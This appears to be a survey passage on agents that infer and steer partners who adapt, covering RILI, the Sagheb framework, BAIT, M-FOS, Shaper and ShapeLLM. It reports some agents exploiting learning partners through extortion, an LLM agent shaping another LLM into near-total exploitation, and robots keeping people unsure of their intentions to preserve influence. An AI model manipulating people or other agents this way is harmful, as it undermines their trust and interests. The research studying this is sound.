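A partner's strategy can keep changing while the dynamics, meaning the rule by which it changes, stay the same. A person who works along the row from left to right picks a new block every time but always follows the same rule. In the commuting example, the driver's rule might be to follow the car after it brakes gently and overtake it after it brakes hard. If, after a month of this, the driver overtakes no matter what the car does, the dynamics have changed.

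Parekh and Losey treat a new partner and a familiar partner who starts adapting differently as the same problem. They write the dynamics as $f_p$, where $p$ identifies the partner's current update rule. The agent does not know $p$, the range of rules it might encounter, or when the rule changes.

### How RILI identifies a partner's dynamics

RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) infers the dynamics from the partner's recent behaviour. In the first version, Parekh and colleagues fed the encoder the last four interactions instead of one, using a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary. A copier and an avoider can look alike after one interaction but rarely do after four. Parekh and Losey later divided the work among four networks:

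1. The *strategy encoder* reads the record of the interaction that has just ended and outputs the partner's strategy in it, $z^i=\mathcal{E}_z(\tau^i)$.
2. The *dynamics encoder* reads the last four strategies and outputs a vector that stands for the partner's current dynamics, $p^i=\mathcal{E}_p(z^i,z^{i-1},z^{i-2},z^{i-3})$.
3. The *predictor* forecasts the next strategy, $\hat z^{\,i+1}=q(p^i,z^i,\tau^i)$.
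4. The *decoder* $\mathcal{D}(\xi,z)$ takes a strategy and the agent's states and actions from an interaction, written $\xi$, and outputs the rewards that the agent should have received at each step.

All partners still share one predictor, but it takes $p^i$ as an extra input. With the same $z^i$ and $\tau^i$, it can forecast the far-right block when $p^i$ stands for copying and the far-left block when $p^i$ stands for avoiding.

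Like LILI, RILI learns without labels. Training adjusts the networks to reduce two errors,

$$\big\|\,r^i-\mathcal{D}(\xi^i,z^i)\big\|\;+\;\big\|\,r^{i+1}-\mathcal{D}(\xi^{i+1},\hat z^{\,i+1})\big\|,$$

where $r^i$ lists the rewards from interaction $i$. The first error is small only if $z^i$ explains the rewards of the interaction it came from. If the robot reached to the right and its rewards kept improving, for example, $z^i$ has to reflect that the person's block was on the right. The second error is small only if the forecast explains the rewards of the next interaction, and it is what trains the dynamics encoder. (A further penalty keeps $p$ and the predicted $z$ close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.)

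The dynamics encoder doesn't directly see the agent's actions, so it may be unable to tell whether someone who picks left, right, left, right is copying a robot that alternates or ignoring it. Parekh and Losey leave the agent's actions out because each $z$ already comes from a full record of an interaction, and they report that this works well in practice. Presumably the strategy encoder learns to encode the agent's actions in $z$ when that improves the forecasts.

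The dynamics encoder and the predictor each output a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is large when the estimate is uncertain. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z,p,\sigma)$ receives all of these outputs. The robot can commit to a block at the end of the row when $\sigma$ is small, but when $\sigma$ is large it can choose one that works tolerably for many strategies, such as the block the person has picked most often.

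The policy needs $p$ as well as $z$ because different partners respond differently to the same action. Suppose the far-right block is the easiest for the robot to reach, so the robot benefits when the person picks it. With a copier, the robot should keep picking that block. With an avoider, it has to reach left to send the person right, and once it has matched them there, they will go left again. As in LILI, the agent gets no separate reward for influencing its partner.

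It is unclear how much the separate dynamics encoder adds, because Parekh and Losey did not compare RILI with its earlier version, which had only one encoder. They compared it with LILI, SILI, soft actor-critic and an informed agent that knew the partner's strategy. Much of the improvement may come from a longer history.

### Simulated partners who change

Parekh and Losey tested RILI in a circle game, a driving task and a reaching task, with four or five kinds of partner in each. Some partners reacted to the agent and others ignored it. After every interaction, the partner's dynamics had a 1% chance of changing, and the agent received no signal when they did.

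RILI's rewards approached those of the informed agent in all three tasks, while LILI's and SILI's stayed closer to those of soft actor-critic. One of the targets in the circle game followed the rule from LILI's original experiment, in which LILI had learned to trap the target near its own starting point. With three other kinds of target also in the game, LILI kept finishing inside the circle and no longer trapped this one, but RILI did trap it.

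In a harder version of the game, the number of possible dynamics was unlimited because each target moved round the circle by its own fixed step, of any size up to half a turn in either direction. The agent met about 300 of these targets over 30,000 interactions. RILI again matched the informed agent, while LILI and SILI did no better than an agent that always goes to the centre. However, the agent's actions did not affect how the targets moved, so this version tests only prediction, not influence.

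Parekh and Losey then froze the networks and brought back the first five targets for 1,000 interactions each. RILI still performed close to the informed agent, which they take as a sign that it remembers old partners, at least to some extent. But this performance may not depend on memory. Two consecutive positions are enough to work out a fixed step, so a network that can handle any step size would do well with a returning target even if it had retained nothing about it. The result does show that training on hundreds of later targets had not ruined RILI's performance with the early ones.

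To find dynamics unlike any in training, the researchers asked people online how they would evade the agent and grouped the answers into four rules. One rule was to jump to the point directly opposite the agent, and another was to go to the far left of the circle if the agent had finished on the right, and otherwise to the far right. Every algorithm did worse at first against these rules. Over 1,000 further interactions, in which the networks continued to learn, RILI recovered to about the level of the informed agent, and LILI and SILI returned to the level of soft actor-critic. These rules are a harder test than the fixed steps because they depend on where the agent goes. However, people only described the rules, which a program then followed perfectly.

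A thousand interactions is a lot to ask of one person, and Parekh and colleagues devised a quicker variant for new partners, RILI-Transfer. It freezes the policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. Before each interaction, the agent takes between 10 and 80 varied trajectories from its past, uses the decoder to estimate the reward each would earn with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. In the driving task, for example, an agent that had learned to pass on the right with an earlier partner could do the same with a new partner who merged to the left, once it had learned to predict the merge. This variant can fail if none of the agent's past trajectories suits the new partner.

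RILI also needs a partner's dynamics to stay the same for several interactions. It uses the three transitions between the four strategies in its input to predict a fourth. If the dynamics have a 1% chance of changing after each interaction, all four transitions follow the same rule about 97% of the time ($0.99^3$). At 20%, this falls to 51%. In the circle game, RILI came close to the informed agent when the chance of a change was 1% or 5%. It did worse at higher rates, though even at 20% it beat the other methods. RILI also had trouble with complicated tasks. When the agent had to match three of eight goals in the right order, it still did worse than the informed agent after 50,000 interactions.

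Recovery can be much faster when only the strategy changes. *CooT* (2025) describes a cooking-game agent that chooses its actions using its recent episodes with a partner as context. The researchers swapped the partner without warning, for instance replacing one that preferred to keep moving with one that preferred to stand still. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to do as well as it normally did with the new partner. The partners' preferences did not depend on how the agent played, so it had to recognise a new strategy but not work out how that strategy would change.

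### Tests with people

The tower-building study in which SILI's rewards never settled also tested RILI-Transfer. The robot had trained with simulated people who built from the bottom up, from the top down or from the middle outwards, but none who built from the ends inwards. Parekh and colleagues found that RILI-Transfer reached higher rewards than SILI with all three groups of participants, including those who built from the ends inwards. With RILI-Transfer, the robot spaced the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the closest one first.

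The study had only 18 people, divided among two algorithms and three ways of building, so each combination had about three people. The main statistical test also appears to have counted the last five towers from each person as 90 independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Parekh and Losey gave people more freedom in a computer game of tag. Participants clicked on the rim of a circle to choose a hiding place and then saw where the agent had finished. The agent never saw where they hid, and it started with no training. In early trials everybody jumped to the point opposite the agent, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle to make play more varied. Otherwise the 22 participants could play however they liked and change their approach at any time. Everyone played against both RILI and LILI. The researchers did not reset either agent between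 participants. Each agent played 15,000 rounds, or roughly 680 per person.

RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI, counting a catch as finishing within half a radius of the person. This is the best evidence that RILI can handle dynamics that people choose.

The researchers also checked whether RILI had influenced the players. The agent started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it could do better if people hid there more often. People who moved at random would hide there half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often against RILI than against LILI. But if everyone played a similar number of rounds, the last 1,000 came from only about two people. The difference could reflect how those two played against each agent, so it is weak evidence that RILI can influence people in general.

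The five-block task tested how quickly RILI could adapt to a new person. The robot first trained for 10,000 interactions with a simulated person who switched between copying it, avoiding it and cycling through the row. Eleven participants, all men, then had 30 interactions with RILI and 30 with LILI. RILI matched their choices significantly more often than LILI overall, and did better with 10 of the 11.

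LILI reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, although the people working with it picked that block in only 33.6% of interactions. This is much like the averaging of copiers and avoiders. If all five blocks are equally likely, the middle block is on average 1.2 places from the person's choice and an end block is 2 places away, so a robot that cannot predict the person does best by choosing the middle block. LILI did best with two participants who copied the robot, because they also came to pick the middle block. RILI picked the middle block 24% of the time, close to the 22% for its human partners.

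RILI did worse than LILI with one participant, who had played differently against the two, apparently by accident. He cycled through the row with LILI, as the simulated person sometimes had, but with RILI he worked from the ends inwards, a pattern that was new to the robot. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that RILI adapts within 30 interactions mainly by recognising dynamics it has already learned.

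The researchers had asked participants to settle on a pattern, stick to it and avoid choosing at random. The study therefore tested whether RILI can tell which dynamics a person follows, but not whether it can adapt when those dynamics change. The tag players were free to change their dynamics, but the researchers did not measure how RILI performed before and after such changes.

### When the agent's own behaviour changes the dynamics

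RILI's training partners changed their dynamics at random, so the agent could detect a change afterwards but not prevent it. In the simulated-road study, people yielded less and less to an autonomous car, probably because the car itself was predictable. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) first reported this loss of influence in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, and they attribute it to people learning to anticipate the car. Within 12 encounters on each type of road, participants who chose from a menu learned to ignore the car, and those at the wheel learned to steer around it.

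Sagheb and colleagues later made this kind of change part of the agent's model. Let $a_R$ and $a_H$ be the actions of the robot and the person, and let $p$ again stand for the rule by which the person changes strategy. A prime marks the value at the next step, which can be a moment or a whole interaction. Then

$$a_H=\pi_H(s,z),\qquad z'=g_S(s,a_R,a_H,z,p),\qquad p'=g_L(s,a_R,a_H,p).$$

The person acts according to the current strategy $z$. The *short-term dynamics* $g_S$ give the next strategy under the current rule, and the *long-term dynamics* $g_L$ change the rule.

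One of their simulated drivers shows why $g_L$ matters. This driver normally waits to see what the autonomous car does and responds. If the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver becomes aggressive and expects the car to respond. After a crash, the driver goes back to responding. The driver therefore becomes aggressive after four merges in a row, but never does if the car merges only at every second encounter. Over 100 encounters, a car that planned with the full model slowed this driver more, and crashed less, than a car that treated each encounter as a separate game.

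The robot observes $s$ but not $z$ or $p$, so it faces a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, in which part of the state is visible and the rest is hidden. The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible combination of $z$ and $p$, and updates it whenever the person acts. The best policy maximises expected total reward given the belief. It may include actions that are useful mainly for what they reveal. For example, the car might edge towards the driver's lane to find out whether the driver still yields before it commits to a merge.

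Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplifications of this model. The model becomes the game in which the car moves first if $z$ is the car's planned actions, the person can see them, and $p$ is dropped. Nothing is then hidden, and the person gives the best response. The model becomes the latent-strategy methods if $p$ is constant and the agent is assumed to find out all the hidden quantities at the next step. The agent then has no reason to test the person, so it acts as though its best estimate of $z$ and $p$ were correct.

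| Method | Partner's strategy | Strategy dynamics | Change in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILI and SILI | Inferred | One learned function for every partner | Not modelled |
| RILI | Inferred | Inferred from the last four interactions | Detected after it happens |
| Framework of Sagheb and colleagues | Inferred | Inferred | Predicted from the agent's actions |

LILI treats a partner's dynamics as constant, but RILI does so only in part, because it re-estimates $p$ after every interaction. RILI cannot forecast how its own actions will change $p$, though this may be due more to its training than its design. Its policy receives $p$ and maximises reward over many interactions, so its critic could in principle learn that merging too often makes a driver less cooperative. It could not learn this from its simulated partners, because their dynamics changed at random.

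The distinction between strategy and dynamics is also partly a choice of notation. If $z$ and $p$ are joined into one vector, a single function updates that vector, as in LILI. Keeping them separate is useful because they change at different speeds and the agent needs different evidence to estimate each.

Sagheb and colleagues compared their framework with RILI in the circle, driving and reaching tasks, using 50 simulated partners for 100 interactions each. The framework influenced partners significantly more often than RILI in all three tasks. RILI had to relearn how a partner responded whenever the partner's rule changed, while the framework's planner could look ahead to the change.

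### Keeping influence over people

A full solution was too slow for a flying drone, so Sagheb and colleagues derived a shortcut that looks only one belief update ahead. They took $z$ to be the person's reward function and $p$ to be the person's estimate of the drone's reward function. The drone then maximised

$$R_R+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p'),$$

where $R_R$ is its ordinary total reward, $\lambda$ is a weight chosen by the designer, and $\mathcal{H}$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every possibility seems equally likely. The second term rewards the drone for keeping the person unsure of what it wants. In practice the drone switched at random between a bold mode, in which it gave way only to people who came very close, and a cautious mode, in which it gave way sooner.

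Eleven participants carried blocks back and forth across a room while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met this drone 25 times and a baseline drone 25 times. The baseline played the game in which the robot moves first, and always gave way at the same distance. The researchers measured influence by how long each drone had to back away. The baseline spent significantly more time backing away ($p<0.001$, where $p$ is now the probability of a difference this large arising by chance).

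The study provides less evidence about influence over time. The baseline drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant. Part of the gap between the drones may also be mechanical, since a drone in bold mode backs away less even when the person behaves the same way. Cautious mode has the opposite effect, and the published averages do not separate the two effects.

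The driving study is a better test because it used the complete framework with an approximate solver. Twenty people used a wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car alongside an autonomous car, which tried to slow them down on a highway and cross ahead of them at an intersection. Each person had 30 encounters with each of three controllers in each setting, or 180 in all. One controller used the framework, one played the game in which the autonomous car moves first, and one played that same game with random noise added to its actions.

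All three cars influenced people at the start. As the drivers gained experience, they found ways around the two game-playing cars. After 30 encounters, the car that used the framework could still slow drivers on the highway and cross first at the intersection. On both roads, people made less progress overall against it than against either alternative ($p<0.001$ for each comparison). It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. The tests used 600 encounters for each controller on each road, but these came from only 20 people, so the exact significance levels deserve less weight than the consistent direction of the results.

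The noisy car lost its influence even though its actions were partly random, so randomness alone does not seem to be enough to keep it. In a survey afterwards, people rated the framework's car as harder to predict than the other two cars and said they had changed their driving more in response to it. The framework's car seems to have kept its influence largely by preventing people from learning what it would do.

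Mun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the framework, now treat this as a defect, arguing that an unpredictable car narrows safety margins and loses people's trust. Their controller, BAIT, weights influence by $\beta$ and trust by $1-\beta$, while a strict limit protects performance in the current encounter. In repeated lane merges, BAIT performed the task about as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and participants trusted it significantly more.

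### What the framework still has to assume

The framework does not prescribe a particular model of the person, but an agent needs one before it can plan. To predict how six more merges would affect a driver, it must have some version of $g_S$ and $g_L$. In the highway simulation, the designers allowed $p$ two values, according to whether the driver or the car moved first. In the drone study, they chose the person's estimate of the drone's reward as the quantity that changes over time. Both choices bring back an explicit model of the learning rule, one level higher than before.

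Learning $g_L$ from data instead would be difficult because examples are scarce. Every pair of consecutive interactions shows how a strategy changed, but the dynamics might change only once in dozens of interactions, and the agent then has to infer both the old rule and the new one. Neither driving study shows that an agent can learn long-term dynamics from people's behaviour alone.

The function $g_L$ is fixed, but the way a partner adapts can change. A driver who turns aggressive after four merges this month might need only two next month, having learned to expect them. The designer could add another level to represent this change, but every model of this kind has a fixed rule at its highest level.

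The framework also assumes that the robot can see the person's position and actions, which RILI does not require. The robot can then update its belief directly from those actions. A car with good sensors can meet this condition on a road, but that may be harder when many of the person's actions are out of view.

An exact solution is rarely practical because the agent has to consider how its belief might change after every sequence of actions, and the number of possibilities grows quickly with the length of $z$ and $p$. In the driving study, Sagheb and colleagues used a solver that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. Each additional person adds another $z$ and $p$, and the researchers leave open which simplifications would make a road with several drivers manageable. BAIT reduces the computation by planning with its average estimates of the driver's strategy and belief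 instead of the full range of possibilities. This makes it fast enough to run on a real vehicle, but an agent that plans as though its best estimate were correct has little reason to test whether a driver has changed.

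## Training across many learning partners so that adaptation is itself learned

One person provides too few examples of long-term adaptation for an agent to learn from, but simulated partners can provide enough. A designer can let a simulated partner learn from scratch for a hundred games, reset it, and repeat this thousands of times with partners that start out differently. *Meta-learning* here means training an agent on many such partners so that it learns how to adapt to new ones.

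The term covers two abilities. An agent can *adapt quickly* to a partner whose strategy is fixed but unknown, as when a self-driving car infers within a minute that the driver behind it is impatient. It can also *steer* a partner who is still learning, as when the car brakes gently for a week so that the driver learns to trust it.

### Recognising a partner within one game

Most of this research uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, each round pays the following, with the agent's payoff first:

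| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all partners are reciprocators, who repeat the agent's last move 90% of the time, and half are coin-flippers, who cooperate 50% of the time regardless of what the agent does. With a reciprocator, always cooperating earns −1.2 per round and always defecting earns −1.8. With a coin-flipper, always cooperating earns −2 and always defecting earns −1. If the agent must commit to one of these strategies, it should cooperate once it is more than 62.5% sure that the partner is a reciprocator. Each time the partner repeats the agent's last move, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by 0.9/0.5. One such response raises the agent's confidence from 50% to 64%, and four raise it to 91%.

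A meta-learned agent can come to do something similar without a list of types. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, generated partners from five random numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They trained a recurrent network on 200,000 games between such partners to predict what comes next in a game from everything so far. The agent then picks action $a$ after history $x$ with probability

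$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;p(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,\hat Q(x,a)\big),$$

where $p(a\mid x)$ is the network's own forecast of the action, $\hat Q$ is the average reward when the network simulates the next 15 rounds, and $\beta$ sets how strongly reward counts. After further training against the random partners, the agent moved rapidly to the best reply to each of several test opponents within a game of 100 rounds.

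The network's weights do not change during a game, so it adapts only through its running memory. This is known as *in-context learning*. Training pushes the network towards the Bayesian forecast because no other forecast has a lower expected error, averaged over many sampled partners. The network's starting beliefs then match the mix of partners the designer sampled. These partners react to the agent but never learn, so training on them alone gives the agent no experience of changing what a partner learns.

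### A game in which each move is a policy

Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, is the method that Lu and colleagues designed for partners who do learn. It treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, the *meta-game*, played on top of the ordinary *inner* game:

- One step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the inner game, such as many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.
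- The state consists of both players' current policies.
- The agent's action is the policy that it will use in the next episode.
- The reward is the agent's return from that episode.

Between episodes the partner learns as it normally would. If $U$ stands for the partner's update rule and $\theta$ for the weights of the agent's *meta-policy*, which chooses its policies, training solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}V_A(\phi_A^t,\phi_P^t)\Big],\qquad \phi_A^{t+1}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\phi_A^t,\phi_P^t),\qquad \phi_P^{t+1}=U(\phi_A^t,\phi_P^t).$$

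LOLA requires a differentiable formula for $U$, whereas M-FOS only requires the outputs from running $U$, so any trial-and-error algorithm can train the meta-policy. M-FOS can also optimize over a much longer horizon, with $T$ set to 100 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma.

A simplified partner shows what there is to learn. Let the partner's policy be a single number $c$, its chance of cooperating in any round, and let the agent choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection for each episode. Against tit-for-tat, one defection gains the partner a point at once, since it scores 0 instead of −1. In the next round the agent retaliates, and the partner loses two points if it has gone back to cooperating. Ignoring the first round, the partner averages $c-2$ per round against tit-for-tat and $-2-c$ against constant defection. A gradient learner therefore raises $c$ after an episode of tit-for-tat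 and lowers it by the same amount after an episode of defection. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at $c=0.5$, a farsighted agent could play as follows:

| Episode | Partner's chance of cooperating | Agent's policy | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Tit-for-tat | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Tit-for-tat | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Tit-for-tat | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Tit-for-tat | −1.2 | −1.2 |
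| 5 | 0.9 | Tit-for-tat | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | Constant defection | 0 | −3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | Tit-for-tat | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 1.0 | Constant defection | 0 | −3 |

If the agent keeps alternating, it averages −0.58 over 100 episodes and the partner averages −2.02. An agent that maximised each episode's return separately would defect from the start, since defection scores $2c-2$, which is higher than $c-2$ whenever the partner cooperates at all. The partner would stop cooperating within five episodes, and the agent would average −1.97.

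M-FOS learned a similar pattern against a real naive learner. It played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperative enough, then alternated between constant defection and a milder exploitative policy. It averaged −0.51, while the naive learner averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 to the learner's −1.52, even with a perfect model of the learner's next step. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself −2 against M-FOS by always defecting. It did worse because each gradient step left it short of the best reply, and M-FOS had switched policy by the next episode.

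To test how much depended on this lag, Lu and colleagues built a partner that sees the agent's next policy and immediately plays a near-best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a close approximation of *zero-determinant extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. This kind of strategy links the two players' scores so that the partner does best by cooperating, but the extorter gains more from that cooperation than the partner does.

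The headline result against LOLA, −0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA, came from training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best-scoring networks. With PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, M-FOS scored only −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is roughly mutual cooperation. A policy that exploits LOLA therefore exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Against the naive learner, PPO did better than the genetic algorithm.

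M-FOS initially lost to LOLA in the game of chicken, in which two players drive at each other and both suffer badly if neither swerves. After its first update, LOLA tends to commit to driving straight. M-FOS, which began each course of learning with a random policy, gave way and scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS also learned its opening policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5.

"Model-free" means that the agent has no explicit model of the partner's learning, but M-FOS did have privileged information in these games because it observed the partner's actual policy parameters (five probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma). In the coin game, where a player loses points if the other takes coins of that player's colour, M-FOS observed only what happened in past episodes. It scored 44 against a PPO learner, which scored −25.

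### Memory within and across episodes

M-FOS in the coin game uses two networks, one that plays and one that selects the first one's policy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one recurrent network, called Shaper. The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory. *History* is what has happened so far in the current episode, which the agent needs to reward or punish a recent move. *Context* is what has happened across episodes, which shows how the partner has been changing. Shaper keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when a new partner arrives.

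The researchers compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a related method without memory of its own. All the partners were naive learners. One test was a finite prisoner's dilemma, scored per round. Another, scored per episode, was a grid world in which players gather "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When players meet, the mix of coins each one holds sets its probability of cooperating.

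| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma (agent, partner) | Grid world (agent, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |

Shaper earned the most in both games. It exploited its partners almost completely in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the grid world they earned nearly four times as much as two naive learners did together. Shaper achieved this by picking up almost all the coins early on, especially the "defect" ones. This steered the partner partly by limiting what it could try, since it had mostly "cooperate" coins to gather and received rewards for using them.

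In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, Shaper needed its memory of earlier episodes only when episodes were short. When researchers cleared that memory between episodes, Shaper's score fell from 0.5 to 0 with two-round episodes but stayed at 0.5 with 100-round episodes, since a long episode reveals the partner's current policy.

Khan and colleagues also question whether the coin game is a good test. The Good Shepherd scored slightly more than Shaper in it because the positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected. An experienced agent could also collect the coins before a beginner reached them, leaving the beginner little to learn from. High scores in the coin game, including those of M-FOS, may therefore be partly due to ordinary skill at the game. The researchers changed what players see so that beginners could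 learn, and they recommend checking for this problem.

### Differentiating through learning, or planning for where it ends

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Meta-MAPG, a method between LOLA and M-FOS that learns only the agent's starting parameters $\phi_A^0$. In each round of training, the designer samples a partner's starting policy and lets both players learn for several steps. Training then adjusts $\phi_A^0$ to raise the agent's total return over those steps, by differentiating through both players' updates. With a new partner, the agent starts from the learned parameters and takes ordinary gradient steps.

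Meta-MAPG thus plans several updates ahead, while basic LOLA plans one, but it still assumes that the partner follows a gradient. Its calculation also grows quickly, and Lu and colleagues report that it handles only seven learning steps in the prisoner's dilemma. They compared M-FOS with their own variant of Meta-MAPG, which uses exact gradients and can handle 100 steps. The variant learned a starting point close to tit-for-tat and did well against naive learners and LOLA, but M-FOS exploited it, scoring −0.67 to the variant's −1.86.

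In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) argue that even a hundred steps may be too few. Their method, FURTHER, infers the partner's changing policy much as LILI does, but its decoder predicts the partner's actions, so the agent has to observe those actions. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the latent strategy, on the assumption that policies change gradually.

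The main difference is the objective. FURTHER maximises the long-run average reward,

$$\rho=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

which depends only on the behaviour that the two players eventually settle into. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but the agent prefers Bach and the partner Stravinsky. The agent gets 2 if both choose Bach and 0 if they choose differently. Say that it gets 1 if both choose Stravinsky. The partner starts out choosing Stravinsky, so the agent can bring it round only by holding out for Bach at 0 per round. If this takes $W$ rounds, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ gains by holding out only if $\gamma^W>1/2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, that means at most 68 rounds. An agent that maximises the average will hold out however long it takes, provided that the partner eventually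 gives in.

In the experiment, FURTHER consistently got a simple learner to choose Bach, while LILI often settled for Stravinsky. Raising LILI's discount factor towards 1 did not fix this, because its learning became unstable. FURTHER also beat LILI in 60.6% of simulated sumo matches between four-legged robots.

The average-reward objective is questionable when the partner is a person. It gives no weight to any finite period of bad outcomes, however long, and people may not keep adapting until they reach a stable pattern. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem in practice by also training the agent to limit losses along the way.

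### Steering language models

M-FOS and Shaper depend on network designs that can't be applied directly to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) instead puts the memory in the prompt. Its agent, ShapeLLM, reads the rules of the game, the last pair of moves and a running count of every outcome so far, then outputs a single token such as "C" or "D". Both players are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. The partner updates its weights with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds, but ShapeLLM updates its own only after five episodes, so ShapeLLM's rewards include the effects of the partner's learning.

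| Game | Two naive learners | ShapeLLM, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. Pairs of naive learners usually chose the safe option, while ShapeLLM led its partner to cooperate. In the last game, the researchers raised ShapeLLM's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the partner ended up far better off as well. The same method can exploit or help the partner, depending on the payoffs.

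The plain prisoner's dilemma result is the most extreme. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4, so the players' scores mean that ShapeLLM defected while its partner cooperated in roughly 96% of rounds. The partner could have scored ten times as much by always defecting. It may have become so cooperative that it hardly ever tried defecting, and so had little evidence that defecting would raise its score.

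Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the extra information in the prompt was not enough by itself. A naive learner given counts from the current episode gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it seemed to benefit at first, but the advantage disappeared when the partner's opening tendencies changed.

They also varied the partner's initial chance of cooperating between about 25% and 75%, and ShapeLLM averaged at least 3.95 in every case. However, they trained a new ShapeLLM agent against each partner, often with different training settings, and scored it with that same partner. The experiment therefore shows that the training procedure works for several starting points, but not that a trained agent can steer a partner it has never met.

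### How quick adaptation makes an agent steerable

In most of these experiments, only one player tries to influence how the other learns. When both try, the result depends on whom they trained with. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied groups that mix naive learners with agents that watch their partners learn over many episodes, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Against naive learners, these agents learned to extort. When two extorters met, each pressured the other into cooperating more. Groups without naive learners remained in mutual defection.

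Meulemans and colleagues also found a weakness in how M-FOS learns. A practical learner updates from a batch of $B$ games played in parallel, so one move in one game affects only about $1/B$ of its next update, whereas the move's immediate payoff counts in full. M-FOS's training rule gives the current episode too much weight relative to later ones, so the move's effect on the partner's learning is lost. When they trained recurrent networks with this rule in a mixed group, all the agents ended up defecting. The same networks cooperated when trained with a rule that balances the two effects correctly.

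Weis and colleagues then removed the separate naive learners. Each of their agents played half its games against other learning agents and half against the random fixed partners described earlier, without knowing which kind it faced. Their payoffs are two points higher throughout, so mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. The agents learned to cooperate with one another, and the researchers traced this through three steps:

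1. Playing against varied fixed partners taught an agent to find the best reply within a single game.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that quickly finds the best reply will cooperate with someone who makes cooperation the best reply.
3. Two extorters that trained against each other moved towards cooperation.

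An agent that adapts quickly within a game takes the role of the naive learner there, even though its weights never change. Its fast adaptation helps it with unfamiliar partners but also lets others steer it.

Two variations support this account. Agents that trained only with other learning agents ended up defecting. So did agents that received a description of their partner at the start of each game, presumably because they no longer had to work out who their partner was and adapt during play.

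The evidence for the individual steps is more mixed. With the prediction-based method, the extorter in step 2 earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With a standard actor-critic algorithm, the extorter earned about 1.25, but some of those agents later went back to defecting in step 3, depending on the random seed.

### The assumption moves into the training partners

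Nobody writes the partner's update rule $U$ into the agent's code, but $U$ is still in the training objective, and someone has to choose the partners that supply it. Meulemans and colleagues state this directly when they define the meta-game, whose dynamics are the other players' fixed learning rules. Weis and colleagues describe their approach as free of hardcoded assumptions about how co-players learn, and Lu and colleagues make a similar claim for M-FOS, but this is true only of the agent's code.

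The simplified partner from the prisoner's dilemma shows how much can depend on this choice. Alternating between tit-for-tat and defection earns about −0.55 per round once that partner cooperates, because the partner changes slowly and returns to cooperation as readily as it abandons it. A partner that switched to the best reply after every episode would hold the same agent to −1, no better than mutual cooperation. A partner that stopped cooperating for good after the third betrayal would hold it to −2 from then on. An agent that could see the partner's policy would notice the change, but its training would not have prepared it for a partner that never resumes cooperating.

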